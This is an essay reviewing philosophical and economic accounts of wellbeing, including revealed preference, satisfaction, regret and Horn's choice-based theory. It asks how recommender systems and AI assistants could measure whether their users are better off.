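# Choice, satisfaction and regret as measures of user wellbeing for AI assistants and recommender systems

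## Wellbeing and the measures that stand in for it

A recommender system is software that ranks a large stock of items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, and shows each user the ones near the top. An AI assistant answers requests made in ordinary language or carries out tasks for the user. Both influence how people spend their time, and the companies that build them need a way to tell whether users end up better off. They can measure what users choose, how satisfied users say they are, what users later regret, or whether users gain more options that they find attractive. These measures often give different results, sometimes for the same hour of use.

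### What wellbeing is

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers also call it welfare or prudential value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it by the words "good for". A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the donor. Wellbeing can be negative, as in a life of unending agony. The term applies to a whole life or part of one, so a life can be good overall and still include a terrible year.

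Three families of theory dominate the debate about what wellbeing consists in.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection to this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give a person whatever experiences they most enjoy for the rest of their life. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to enter the machine.

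Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and many of them count only the desires the person would still have if fully informed. Their view has difficulty with people like John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics find this elitist, and some theorists respond with a hybrid theory in which the listed goods benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them.

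A few proposals fall outside all three families. In *CHOICE*, for example, Walter Horn proposes that free choice itself is the source of the value. Philosophers still disagree about which account is right, and people building video feeds can't wait for them to agree.

### Accounts and measures

An account of wellbeing is a claim about what wellbeing consists in, while a measure of wellbeing is something observable that people use as evidence of it. Hedonism, for example, is an account, and a survey question about how pleasant the last hour was is a measure, even if hedonism is true. A measure can be wrong, and it can be raised without improving wellbeing. Similarly, a thermometer usually rises when the room warms, but it reads too high in direct sun, and holding a match under the bulb raises the reading without warming the house.

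*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that on most accounts nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so developers have to use proxies. A proxy has high construct validity when it relates closely to what it stands for, but more convenient proxies are often less valid. Income, for example, is easy to record but often does not translate into life satisfaction. Proxies that seem sensible can also be weak. Illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing in a study that Gabriel and colleagues cite, although one would expect it to be a strong guide near the end of life.

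*Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) defines reliability as giving the same score again under similar conditions. A reliable measure can still lack validity because it measures the wrong thing. For example, a server can log time spent watching to the second, but that precision doesn't show whether watching did the viewer any good.

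Accounts of wellbeing are most easily confused with measures of it when the measure is choice, partly for historical reasons. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this move explains why desire theories now dominate. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2012) argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute wellbeing but can serve as evidence of it, whichever theory of wellbeing is correct. Hausman and McPherson had argued earlier, in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), that people sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false, and sometimes prefer things for reasons other than their own interest. *A defence of informed preference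 satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the opposing view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their informed preferences.

Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out the three conditions under which, in Hausman's account, a person's choices are good evidence of their wellbeing: the person has true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible, judges competently what is good for them, and is aiming at their own wellbeing. Someone who knows that a drink contains arsenic, knows that dying would be bad for her, and is looking after herself will not drink it, so her choice is good evidence. A smoker who knows the harm but smokes out of weakness of will fails the third condition. So does a hungry person who gives her sandwich to a hungrier stranger, though few people would call that a mistake.

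To check the conditions without first adopting a theory, Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that the same platitudes can support other measures, including surveys of life satisfaction. Treating choice as evidence therefore gives it no privileged place. This does no harm when the measures agree, but when they diverge, a policy-maker who has declined to pick a theory has no reason to follow one measure over another. Hersch has governments in mind, but a company with click logs, survey scores and complaints is in much the same position. The objection seems to us a fair one against anyone who hopes to avoid the philosophy entirely.

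### The basic terms

A person's option set consists of the alternatives open to them at a given moment. An attractive option is one they would want. A catalogue of ten thousand films may contain only six that a particular viewer would want to see.

Revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. If someone takes the tram while the bus is running, the observer infers that they prefer the tram. The inference depends on which options were available, since an observer can't tell whether someone who takes the tram on a day without buses prefers it to the bus.

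Engagement consists of clicks, views, time spent and return visits. These record users' choices, so engagement is a form of revealed preference, and *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses the two terms for the same data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates what recommendations are worth by the extra engagement they generate. It says that better customer retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but its model is a model of choice, so the link to welfare is an assumption. The link is doubtful in some cases. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) mentions users who reply to a post because it made them angry, click only to find out what an item is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. It also notes that some forms of engagement, such as pressing a "like" button, are better evidence of what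 a person values than a click alone.

Satisfaction is a person's favourable report on an item, a session or their life as a whole. These are three separate judgements, so someone can like every video they watch in a week and still dislike the week as a whole.

Regret is a person's later judgement or feeling that they should have chosen otherwise. Machine learning has a technical term with the same name. In a "bandit" problem, called after the slot machine, an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it does not know, and its regret after $T$ rounds is

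$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ the average reward of the option it picked in round $t$. Suppose the reward is a click. If the most clickable video would draw 60 clicks in 100 showings, and the algorithm's own picks draw 45 on average, its regret is 15 clicks. An algorithm that showed the most clickable video every time would have no regret at all, whatever its users thought the next morning.

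Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, draw this contrast and treat regret as a loss to the user. They study recommendations of places to go, where a bad suggestion can mean a wasted journey. They define regret as the benefit of the best activity available to the user minus the benefit of the recommended one, after subtracting travel costs from both. By this definition, a diner who follows a recommendation to a celebrated restaurant across town has lost something if he would have done better at the café round the corner. This is closer to the everyday meaning of regret, but it is still a calculated quantity, and a diner who never finds out about the café has nothing to regret in the ordinary sense.

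### One evening

In an invented example, a man opens a video app at eight in the evening and watches recommended videos until eleven. He watches nine and picks each one freely. When prompted, he rates the session 4 out of 5. The next morning he wishes he had stopped after an hour. He also finds that he missed the midnight deadline to sign up for a course he wanted to take.

The engagement figures are excellent, at nine views and 180 minutes. The man could have stopped after any video but kept going, so an observer working from revealed preference would infer that he preferred each next video to stopping, and also to the sign-up page, which was open the whole time. The inference about the sign-up page is shaky because he may have forgotten the deadline. If he had, he held no true belief about what he was giving up, and Hausman's first condition fails. His choices may still be decent evidence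 about which videos he likes.

The evening also scores well on satisfaction. In a post on its recommendation system, YouTube describes surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. All three hours of the session count under that rule.

The man regrets the second and third hours but not the first, so recording the whole evening as good or as bad would be equally wrong.

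Counting his options gives yet another result. The app has as many videos in the morning as it had the night before, and the number of things available to him has hardly changed. But he finds one fewer of those things attractive, and that one may have mattered more to him than any video in the app.

All three readings are true. He picked the videos, he enjoyed the session enough to give it a 4, and he wishes he had stopped. Choosing a theory of wellbeing doesn't immediately settle whether the session was good for him. A hedonist needs to know how much pleasure the last two hours brought compared with what the course would have brought. A desire theorist has to weigh his wish for one more video against his wish to take the course. An objective list theorist will probably care about what he would have learned from the course, and still needs to know whether it was any good.

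Researchers run into the same problem with real data. When independent measures of wellbeing agree, that is some reason to trust them. But Lange and Grünbaum report that psychological measures often diverge from economic ones, and that reports made in the moment often diverge from reports made afterwards, as the rating at eleven and the regret at breakfast do.

### When a system ranks on the measure

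A poor measure of wellbeing gives a researcher a wrong number, but if a company uses it to rank items, it also changes what people see. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes three points at which this can happen. Developers can add the measure to the objective that a model is trained to maximise. They can track it as a headline figure and prefer to launch changes that raise it. They can also use it when serving items, to add, remove or reorder them directly.

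The problem with ranking by such a measure is partly statistical. Suppose a video's score $M$ is the sum of its value to the viewer, $V$, and everything else that keeps people watching, $E$, such as a cliffhanger, a misleading title or autoplay. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a video that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in value. Ranking by $M$ therefore selects for $E$ as much as for $V$. Viewers are still better off in this case than with videos picked at random. They do worse if the things that raise $E$ also lower $V$, or if video makers notice what ranks well and produce more of it.

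YouTube ran into this problem and changed its measures. Clicks were a poor guide, because a viewer looking for tennis highlights might click through several videos of fans talking about the match before finding any tennis. In 2012 the company added watch time to the system, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, and the post's author gives the example of nights when he stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language. Stray and colleagues warn more generally that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify. YouTube next added surveys. It still combines measures, and in 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted the company's Beaupré on its use of likes, dislikes and survey responses alongside viewing behaviour.

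Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given, and YouTube holds back some real answers to test the predictions. This is a sensible way to check whether the model predicts ratings, but it cannot show whether a rating of four or five means the time was well spent.

A system also affects the data that its developers later learn from. A user chooses freely, but from a short list that the app composed, and those choices help determine the next list. Uğurel and Yabe point out that choices already reflect temptation and habit, and that a system that ranks items based on those choices inherits these influences and may amplify them through feedback. Users also adapt to the system. Gabriel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people using deliberately worsened versions of a search engine succeeded as often as with the original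 because they changed how they searched. The decline in quality could not have been detected from the success rate alone.

A score can even rise without any change in what users like. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models a platform whose payoff is the total of its users' reported ratings. In this model, the payoff rises when a group of users agree to give a positive rating to items they would honestly have rated zero.

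The log records the man's evening as 180 minutes and a rating of 4. It won't include the wish he had at breakfast or the course he missed unless somebody asks him about them, and a model trained on that log will treat the evening as one to repeat.

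## Which of a person's choices show what is good for them

A company that learns from a man's viewing log counts the ninth video of his evening the same way as the first, even if he regrets watching the ninth but not the first. The log is still useful evidence, because he probably knows better than anyone else which videos he likes. Several economists and philosophers have therefore tried to work out which choices should count as evidence of what is good for a person.

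### The case for choice

Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, lists three reasons economists have given for linking choice to wellbeing. The first is that choices reveal preferences that people want satisfied. The second is that choices are a good guide to subjective wellbeing, meaning how people feel about their lives. The third, which Ferreira calls individual sovereignty, is that choices deserve respect because they are the person's own. Unlike the other two, this reason would still have some force if people often chose badly.

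There is some evidence that people judge their own interests well. Ferreira cites a 2005 study by Waldfogel in which people valued things they had bought for themselves 18% more per dollar than Christmas and Hanukkah presents from friends and family, leaving sentimental value aside. Friends and family chose less well even though they know a person far better than a government or a company does. But the study covers consumer goods, which most people have had plenty of practice buying.

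Choice also has practical advantages, which Edelman (2021), a critic of revealed preference, describes fairly in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. Choices reflect fine details of a person's circumstances and show what the person does when two good things compete, which may differ from what they say they want. Choices cover almost every part of life, people who aren't articulate can still make them, and they leave records, such as purchase histories, that others can check. An observer who overrules someone's choices also has to substitute another judgement, often their own.

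Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in 1938, did not intend it as a guide to wellbeing. In a passage that Edelman quotes, Samuelson wrote that nothing in his paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing a confusion between welfare economics and the study of consumer behaviour. An observer can predict from someone's past choices that they will buy cigarettes tomorrow without learning whether the cigarettes are good for them.

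Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, traces the confusion to two meanings of "prefer". A behavioural preference includes everything that moves a person to act, so by definition people always choose what they most prefer in this sense. A genuine preference includes only what attracts or repels them. For example, Jill would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. She behaviourally prefers the water but genuinely prefers the wine. Fanciullo argues that wellbeing corresponds to genuine preference, and that choice is too loosely connected to genuine preference even to be evidence of it.

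This seems too strong. One of Fanciullo's examples is people who go to the dentist while loathing the thought of it. They choose something that doesn't attract them, but the visit is usually good for them, and their choice is better evidence of that than their feelings that morning. Fanciullo's claim is mainly about the immediate benefit of seeming to get what one is attracted to, which is only part of how well a life goes.

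### Norah's snack

Ferreira tests the competing proposals on an invented case in which Norah can have an apple or a Snickers bar. She picks the apple a week in advance, but when she gets to choose again on the day, she takes the Snickers.

This case comes from a field experiment in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). The researchers offered free snacks to people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. Each person chose either fruit (an apple or a banana) or junk food (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts) to be delivered a week later. When the researchers returned, they unexpectedly let everyone choose again. They analysed 200 people in four groups of 50. The groups differed in whether people made each choice in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, or straight after lunch.

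Hungry people picked more junk food for the following week than people who had just eaten, but the change between the choice made in advance and the choice made on the day was larger. According to Ferreira's summary, between 62% and 82% of those who had chosen fruit in advance, depending on the group, switched to junk food on the day.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch by the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate. In their numerical example, a healthy option yields 25 units of benefit when the person gets it and 200 in the next period, while an unhealthy option yields 100 in each. The person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. On the day, the two options are worth

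$$\text{healthy: } 25 + 0.5 \times 200 = 125, \qquad \text{unhealthy: } 100 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150.$$

One period earlier, all the benefits lie in the future, so the person halves all of them:

$$\text{healthy: } 0.5 \times (25 + 200) = 112.5, \qquad \text{unhealthy: } 0.5 \times (100 + 100) = 100.$$

The person picks the healthy option in advance and the unhealthy one on the day, although neither the options nor the weights have changed. Without the halving, the healthy option totals 225 and the unhealthy one 200. The healthy option is therefore better if the extra weight on the present is a mistake, but we can't tell from these totals whether it is.

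### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to decide whether Norah made a mistake. They describe each choice by a set of options $X$ and an ancillary condition $d$. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that a planner would not treat as relevant, such as the time of choosing or which option is the default. If $C(X,d)$ is whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, then

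$$x \, P^* \, y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ that counts as evidence and has } x, y \in X.$$

$x$ is better than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Norah has chosen each snack once when the other was available, so neither counts as better than the other.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a reversal very like Norah's. Some people would trust her earlier choice because she made it before she faced temptation. Others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. We can't tell from patterns of choice which view is right, so Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices and accept the ambiguity. They would treat hunger differently from timing, as part of the option itself, because how hungry Norah is when she eats changes what the snack is like for her. If she planned to have chocolate when hungry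 and fruit when full, her choices wouldn't conflict.

On this view choices count "because they are choices", regardless of what led to them. Bernheim explains elsewhere that inferring wellbeing from choice and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties, and that he and Rangel instead define welfare in terms of choice. Welfare in their sense is therefore a standard for judging policies, and it may not match how well Norah's life goes.

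The relation can't go round in a circle. Suppose $a$ ranks above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$, and someone offers the person all three. The person has to pick one, but $c$ rules out $a$, $a$ rules out $b$, and $b$ rules out $c$, so at least one of the rankings must be false. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the relation never overrules a choice that counts as evidence, and that every other relation with this property makes fewer comparisons.

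A drawback of this rule is that it often gives no ranking. Because the definition requires "never", a single reversal permanently removes a ranking. Suppose Norah chooses between an apple and a Snickers every day and has a 98% chance of taking the apple each time. The chance that she never takes the Snickers is about 87% over a week, but it falls to $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, over a hundred days, and to less than 0.1% over a year. An observer with a week of data will probably rank the apple higher, while an observer with a year of data will almost certainly have no ranking, despite having much better evidence that Norah likes apples. Ferreira credits this criticism to Rubinstein and Salant.

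Bernheim and Rangel let an observer delete suspect choices, such as those made in confusing or manipulative situations, before applying the rule. The observer must justify each deletion. This helps, but the observer needs a way to tell which choices are suspect.

### Choices made after deliberation

One common answer is to exclude choices that people made without thinking. In a 2004 model of addiction that Ferreira describes, a person switches between a "hot" mode, in which a cue sets off the addictive behaviour whatever the person prefers, and a "cold" mode, in which the person considers every alternative and its consequences. Only choices made in the cold mode count as evidence of what is good for the person. Hausman supports a similar rule on philosophical grounds, because he views a preference as the result of deliberating about what one has most reason to do.

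People tend to choose impulsively when food is within reach and to deliberate when it is a week away. An observer who applies this rule to Norah will disregard the choice she makes on the day and conclude that the apple is better for her.

The observer rarely knows how much Norah deliberated. Researchers rely on indirect signs, such as eye movements or brain scans, and often take them from studies of other people. A finding that most people choose snacks on impulse doesn't show that Norah did. She may have remembered that she had a long afternoon ahead and decided that the apple wouldn't be enough.

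### Choices the person confirms

Ferreira would let Norah decide which of her choices to delete. At the time of the evaluation, the observer asks her whether she would want herself to make a choice again with the same options and in the same conditions. If she would, the choice is confirmed. Her answer is a meta-choice, which can differ from her prediction of what she would actually choose. The two differed in more than a quarter of the answers in a survey by Benjamin and colleagues.

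In Ferreira's example, Norah says a week after the snack that she would want to repeat her choice of the Snickers but not her choice of the apple. The apple choice therefore doesn't count as showing what is good for her, and the Snickers is better for her by her own judgement at that time. If she had given the opposite answers, the apple would be better for her.

Confirmed choice can also fail to settle which option is better for someone. Suppose Norah smokes every day and tells the observer that she wants to quit. The rule based on reversals ranks smoking above not smoking, because she has never done anything else. Ferreira takes no position, because she chooses to smoke but her meta-choice is to quit. In a payoff example that he borrows, smoking gives her 2 and abstaining gives her 1 while she is healthy. Once her health has declined, smoking gives her 0 and abstaining gives her −1. Smoking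 always gives her one unit more than abstaining, but it also ruins her health, so she ends up with 0 when she could have had 1 by never smoking. Ferreira advises a government to leave smoking legal and offer free consultations to people who want to stop. In a 2019 report, 52.7% of smokers in Great Britain said they wanted to stop.

He defends the proposal on the same three grounds for trusting choice. On preference satisfaction, he argues that people don't want every preference they have ever revealed to count today. Norah thinks carefully, buys standard travel insurance, and later wishes she had bought the premium policy. She deliberated and never reversed the choice, so under both of the other rules the standard policy is better for her, although she disagrees. In another case, she always ordered pork chops until she came to object to animal suffering, and now she orders the vegetarian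 roast. This counts as a conflict under the rule based on reversals, but Norah has simply changed her mind. Many habitual choices also have good reasons behind them, even if the person didn't think about them at the time.

Ferreira argues that meta-choices reveal aspects of subjective wellbeing that behaviour alone doesn't, such as regret and whether people are living by their values. They can also distinguish between people who behave alike. For example, if two students put off studying to watch television, one who is happy to do so will confirm the choice and one who is ashamed of it will not. Ferreira concedes that confirmed choices don't show how intense or pleasant an experience was.

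On sovereignty, he argues that respecting a person means respecting the choices they want respected. This is his most persuasive argument, but it makes Norah's answer on the day of the evaluation decisive, even though she may answer differently a week later.

Ferreira gives the example of Norah, who loved a theatre matinee last Wednesday but says this Wednesday, after a night of heavy drinking, that she wouldn't want to go again. He thinks her friend Maria is right not to invite her today, but shouldn't assume that Norah won't want to go next Wednesday. He suggests that Maria ask her about next Wednesday directly. Decisions such as how much to save for retirement are harder, because people may overlook later consequences or misjudge their future tastes. For these, he suggests reminding people of the consequences before they answer.

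Economists also distrust self-reports because people lose nothing by answering falsely. Ferreira agrees but argues that a report can still change what an observer should believe. For instance, a customer's bad review of a product is a reason to doubt that buying it was good for the customer. He expects fairly honest answers about shopping and work, and much less honest ones about crime or tax avoidance. For difficult subjects, he would give people impartial information, ask the question in several ways and perhaps have them take an oath to tell the truth. A choice that the person would still want to make under these conditions is a "well-considered" confirmed choice.

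This brings deliberation back in. Ferreira answers that the person now both deliberates and decides which choices count, whereas the reason-based rule leaves that decision to an observer. The difference is real, but somebody still has to design the conditions, and an observer who picks which consequences to remind Norah of can influence what she says. Fanciullo adds that people are often wrong about their own feelings, so even their honest answers may be mistaken. Ferreira's case rests mostly on invented examples, and he calls for experiments that compare the rules directly.

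### Choices that express a person's values

All of these rules start from the options in front of Norah, whereas Edelman starts from how people come to have their options. Someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues has picked it over silence and over a weaker joke. He had already decided to look out for chances to be witty, which produced the jokes he picked from. Edelman calls this earlier decision an attentional policy. Such policies compete for attention, so a person searching for a joke has less left for being tactful.

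People adopt these policies for different reasons. Some reasons are instrumental, meaning that the policy is a means to something else. For example, a driver watches the road to avoid a crash, and an employee speaks carefully to avoid being fired. Other reasons are constitutive. A person may decide to be more honest with friends because they see honesty as part of a good friendship. Edelman proposes that policies held for constitutive reasons are a person's values. A choice is meaningful if one of these values guided the person to it.

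He sketches an interview to test for this, in which the interviewer first checks that the person really has the policy. Someone who claims to look for chances to be vulnerable should be able to name some recent ones and know when the policy doesn't apply, such as when giving directions to a stranger. The interviewer then asks why the policy is a good one. If the person gives a few reasons that all point to one result, that suggests an instrumental policy, while scattered reasons and a feeling that there are more to discover suggest a constitutive one.

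The interviewer also asks whether the employee would be glad to stop speaking carefully if it turned out to have no effect on whether he kept his job. Another question is whether the person would hand the task over to a clone. Many drivers would happily let a clone watch the road, but sending one to be honest with a friend would defeat the purpose. The interviewer also asks whether the person keeps checking that the policy is working, since such checking suggests that the policy is a means to an end. Edelman reports that these tests almost always agree, but he gives no figures.

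Edelman's main example is Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it is the only way to feed her children and that she might otherwise lose them. She also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. The interviewer checks that responsibility is one of her values, then asks what other options she considered. She will have found many different ways of taking responsibility if that value guided her search, and a narrower set of options if she was desperate to feed her children. In the second case, Edelman would say that Janet prefers a situation in which she could choose by her values, and would not count her choice as a preference for the job.

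The purpose of excluding forced choices is to stop rewarding companies that leave people no alternative. Edelman notes that a company can get people to choose its product by making them need it, as when people can't find work without a social media account.

However, given Janet's alternatives, the job probably was better for her than no job, and a planner who ignored her choice entirely might think that closing the company would do her no harm. Edelman also suggests asking people who make such choices whether they wish the situation had been different, which deals with this problem better. He isn't sure how to work the answers into a calculation.

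Edelman admits that his interview method needs more introspection and fluency than revealed preference, and that its results are much harder to verify. He doesn't claim that anyone could run such interviews on the scale a recommender system needs, and he isn't sure researchers can overcome these problems. In his 2021 draft, the appendix for a sample interview is marked "to be done".

### Whether inconsistent choices need correcting

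The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is a hidden ranking for these methods to find. Thoma (2021), *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out and replies to the argument of Sugden's 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*.

Sugden calls preferences "integrated" if they are consistent, stable and the same in every context. Many economists accept that people's choices aren't like this, but assume that each person has integrated preferences underneath, like a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Sugden replies with the example of a cafeteria where customers take whichever snack is at eye level. The position of a snack affects which of its features they notice, and so how much weight they give to taste, health or cost. Attention affects the choice in the same way wherever the snacks are, so there is no reason to call one choice a true preference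 and another a distortion. Even a perfectly rational customer might choose this way, because there may be no exact answer to how much health is worth giving up for better taste.

Sugden therefore ranks sets of options instead of individual snacks. By his Opportunity Criterion, a person is better off whenever options are added to their set and none are removed. So Norah is better off with both snacks available than with only one, however inconsistently she chooses between them. The criterion can't rank a choice between an apple and a Snickers against a choice between a banana and a bag of crisps, because neither set contains the other.

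Thoma accepts much of the criticism and presents part of it as a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may be only loosely related to what the person wants now. Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but we can't conclude from this that an ignorant person has no interest in books.

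Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's relation remains usable because it doesn't need hidden preferences. People have desires about features of their options, such as wanting a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty, and they form preferences from these desires when they have to choose. If someone never picks $y$ over $x$, this suggests $x$ serves their desires better overall. If they sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, their desires may be too imprecise to rank the two, or the observer may not know enough to rank them. In both cases Thoma would leave the ranking open. She would discard a choice only on clear evidence of a mistake, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat.

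This makes it reasonable to draw no conclusion from Norah's two choices. The argument is less convincing if she took the apple on 358 days of the year and the Snickers on seven, since a few lapses are weak evidence that her desires leave the matter open. Thoma grants that her approach leaves gaps but points out that Sugden's criterion does too.

Thoma's main worry about her approach is paternalism. She and Sugden both want an economics that defers to people's view of their own interests, but her approach allows an observer to overrule a choice that serves the person's ends badly. Thoma calls this "means paternalism" and isn't sure it is acceptable. If respect for people requires deferring to them even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it may also require deferring to them when they are wrong about how to get it. An adviser who accepted this argument could tell the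 vegetarian what is in the mince pie, but would have to let her decide whether to order it.

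## A theory that makes free choice the source of wellbeing

The economists and philosophers who argue over cases like Norah's snack mostly treat her choices as evidence of what is good for her, or as a standard for judging policies. In *CHOICE*, the philosopher Walter Horn makes the stronger claim that things become good for people partly because people freely choose them, so his theory is an account of wellbeing.

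### The two conditions

Horn's definition applies to a person $P$ and a state of affairs $S$, such as having a cheese or owning a car. $S$ is intrinsically good for $P$ at time $t$ if and only if

1. $P$ freely chooses $S$ at $t$; and
2. by physical law and under ordinary conditions, $S$ will help to cause a later increase either in $P$'s ability to make successful choices or in the attractive alternatives that $P$ can freely choose.

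A free choice that creates no further options fails the second condition. A windfall fails the first because the person didn't choose it, even if it creates many options. Something can meet both conditions and still be immoral, because the definition covers only what is good for the chooser. It also doesn't have to be the best thing they could have chosen.

Horn relies on the common-sense view that people lack autonomy to the extent that they have to choose something they don't find attractive, rather than analysing what makes a choice free. Edelman's Janet, who takes a bad job to feed her children, is largely unfree by this standard, so the job isn't intrinsically good for her. It can still be instrumentally good, because her wages will give her more to choose from later. This seems right, and it avoids treating the job as worthless to her. But Janet's freedom is a matter of degree, and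 the definition requires each choice to be either free or not.

A choice is successful if the person gets what they approved of beforehand. If a diner orders a dish, receives it and dislikes it, the choice was still a success. Later regret doesn't undo a success either, though it may affect what the person chooses next.

An alternative counts only if the person finds it attractive. For example, Horn says that beef dishes on a menu are irrelevant to a vegan. By Sugden's Opportunity Criterion, however, adding those dishes would make the vegan better off. Horn also notes that tastes change, so applying the second condition requires predicting what the person will find attractive in future.

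The man who watched videos until eleven chose all nine of them, and each choice was a success. The first hour may have left him rested and better able to do other things. The next two hours probably kept him from the course, which would have given him options he wanted. On Horn's theory, then, it is plausible that only the first hour was good for him.

### Cheese, video games and the experience machine

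Horn's main example is Oona, who wants a whole wheel of Camembert. A simple desire theory implies that getting it is good for her because she wants it. Horn says it can be good for her only if the craving doesn't come from addiction and the cheese doesn't damage her health or finances so much that she has fewer or narrower successful choices later. If she eats the whole wheel in half an hour and makes herself ill, it isn't good for her.

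Suppose instead that Oona eats the cheese over two weeks and comes to no harm. The definition requires an increase in her later choices, and a harmless treat doesn't obviously produce one. Horn could say that small pleasures keep people healthy and active, which may often be true. But if it isn't true in Oona's case, the theory implies that the cheese did her no intrinsic good.

He treats video games similarly. If a joyless life would be shorter, or contain fewer free choices, than one full of video games, more play may be good for the player. If playing greatly reduces the player's earning capacity or exercise, more play can't be good. Enjoyment matters here only through its effects. Suppose two people both want to play for an hour tonight, and one has a wonderful time while the other is bored, but the hour makes no difference to what either can do afterwards. CHOICE rates both hours equally,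 which a hedonist would find absurd.

Horn applies the same test to sessions in Nozick's experience machine. An afternoon in the machine might refresh someone and so be good for them, while a lifetime in it would end their dealings with the outside world. He also thinks people are right to distinguish a real pony from a simulated one, so simulated successes presumably don't count. If they did, a machine that simulated a long series of satisfying choices would easily pass his test.

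This agrees with the common view that entering the machine for life is a mistake. On Horn's theory it is a mistake because the person loses later choices, whereas many people object that life in the machine isn't real. Someone whose illness had left them almost nothing to choose would lose very little by entering for good. The machine still wouldn't be intrinsically good for them, but under CHOICE they would have no strong reason to stay out.

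### Creating value and being wrong about it

Horn calls the theory "voluntaristic" because it implies that nothing is good or bad for anyone unless somebody values it. Valuing includes wanting, enjoying and approving as well as choosing. A world whose inhabitants were indifferent to everything would contain no value. But valuing a thing isn't enough to make it good, so people can be mistaken in what they value.

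Horn calls the theory "objective" because he thinks people can be wrong about what is good for them in the same way that they can be wrong about whether London is in England. If Oona says that she likes Camembert, it would be very odd for her to be wrong, so Horn classes that judgement as subjective. He also classes judgements as subjective if people make them because they want them to be true. But whether the cheese is good for Oona depends on what it will do to her later choices, and that depends on her digestion and her bank balance. Everyone, including Oona, could be wrong about that.

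On Horn's theory, Oona can help to create a value and still be mistaken about it, because choosing something and judging it to be good are different acts. Her choice contributes to the value of the cheese, but her opinion that the cheese is good for her does not. Horn draws on Ralph Barton Perry, who objected in 1932 that if judging things valuable made them valuable, the judgement would create the fact that made it true.

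This is coherent, though the label "objective" depends on a narrow definition of "subjective". L. W. Sumner calls a theory subjective if it makes wellbeing depend on the person's attitudes, which CHOICE does. Horn replies that this definition counts too many theories as subjective. The verdict on the Camembert is the same under either definition.

A more serious question is whether the second condition fits with voluntarism. Horn criticises desire theorists who count only fully informed desires, because the extra information then adds value that nobody created by valuing anything. A critic could say the same about the laws of digestion. Horn suggests that an outside factor is acceptable if it works by producing more of the acts that create value, and the second condition is about further free choices, which are such acts. This answers the criticism, but it explains the value of a choice by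 the choices that follow it, so a critic could call the theory circular.

### Horn's case against desire theories and hedonism

Horn adapted the structure of his theory from the American philosopher Everett Hall. In the hedonist version, something is good for a person if, by physical law, it will help to raise the ratio of pleasure to displeasure in the rest of their life. This version already allows people to be wrong about their own good, as when they choose a binge that ends in misery. But Horn thinks a critic can still ask why pleasure should be valuable, so he replaces it with successful free choice. He finds the link between what people freely choose and what is good for them very hard to deny, and he points to the phrase "a choice item". The phrase is weak support, since people also talk about poor choices.

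The advantage Horn stresses most is that his definition of wellbeing includes autonomy. Hedonists and desire theorists have to explain why an addict who gets the drug isn't better off, whereas Horn excludes unfree choices. He says this avoids the problems of coercion and addiction, but it does so only if we already know which choices are free. Many smokers want to stop, and without an account of freedom we can't tell whether their choice to smoke another cigarette meets the first condition.

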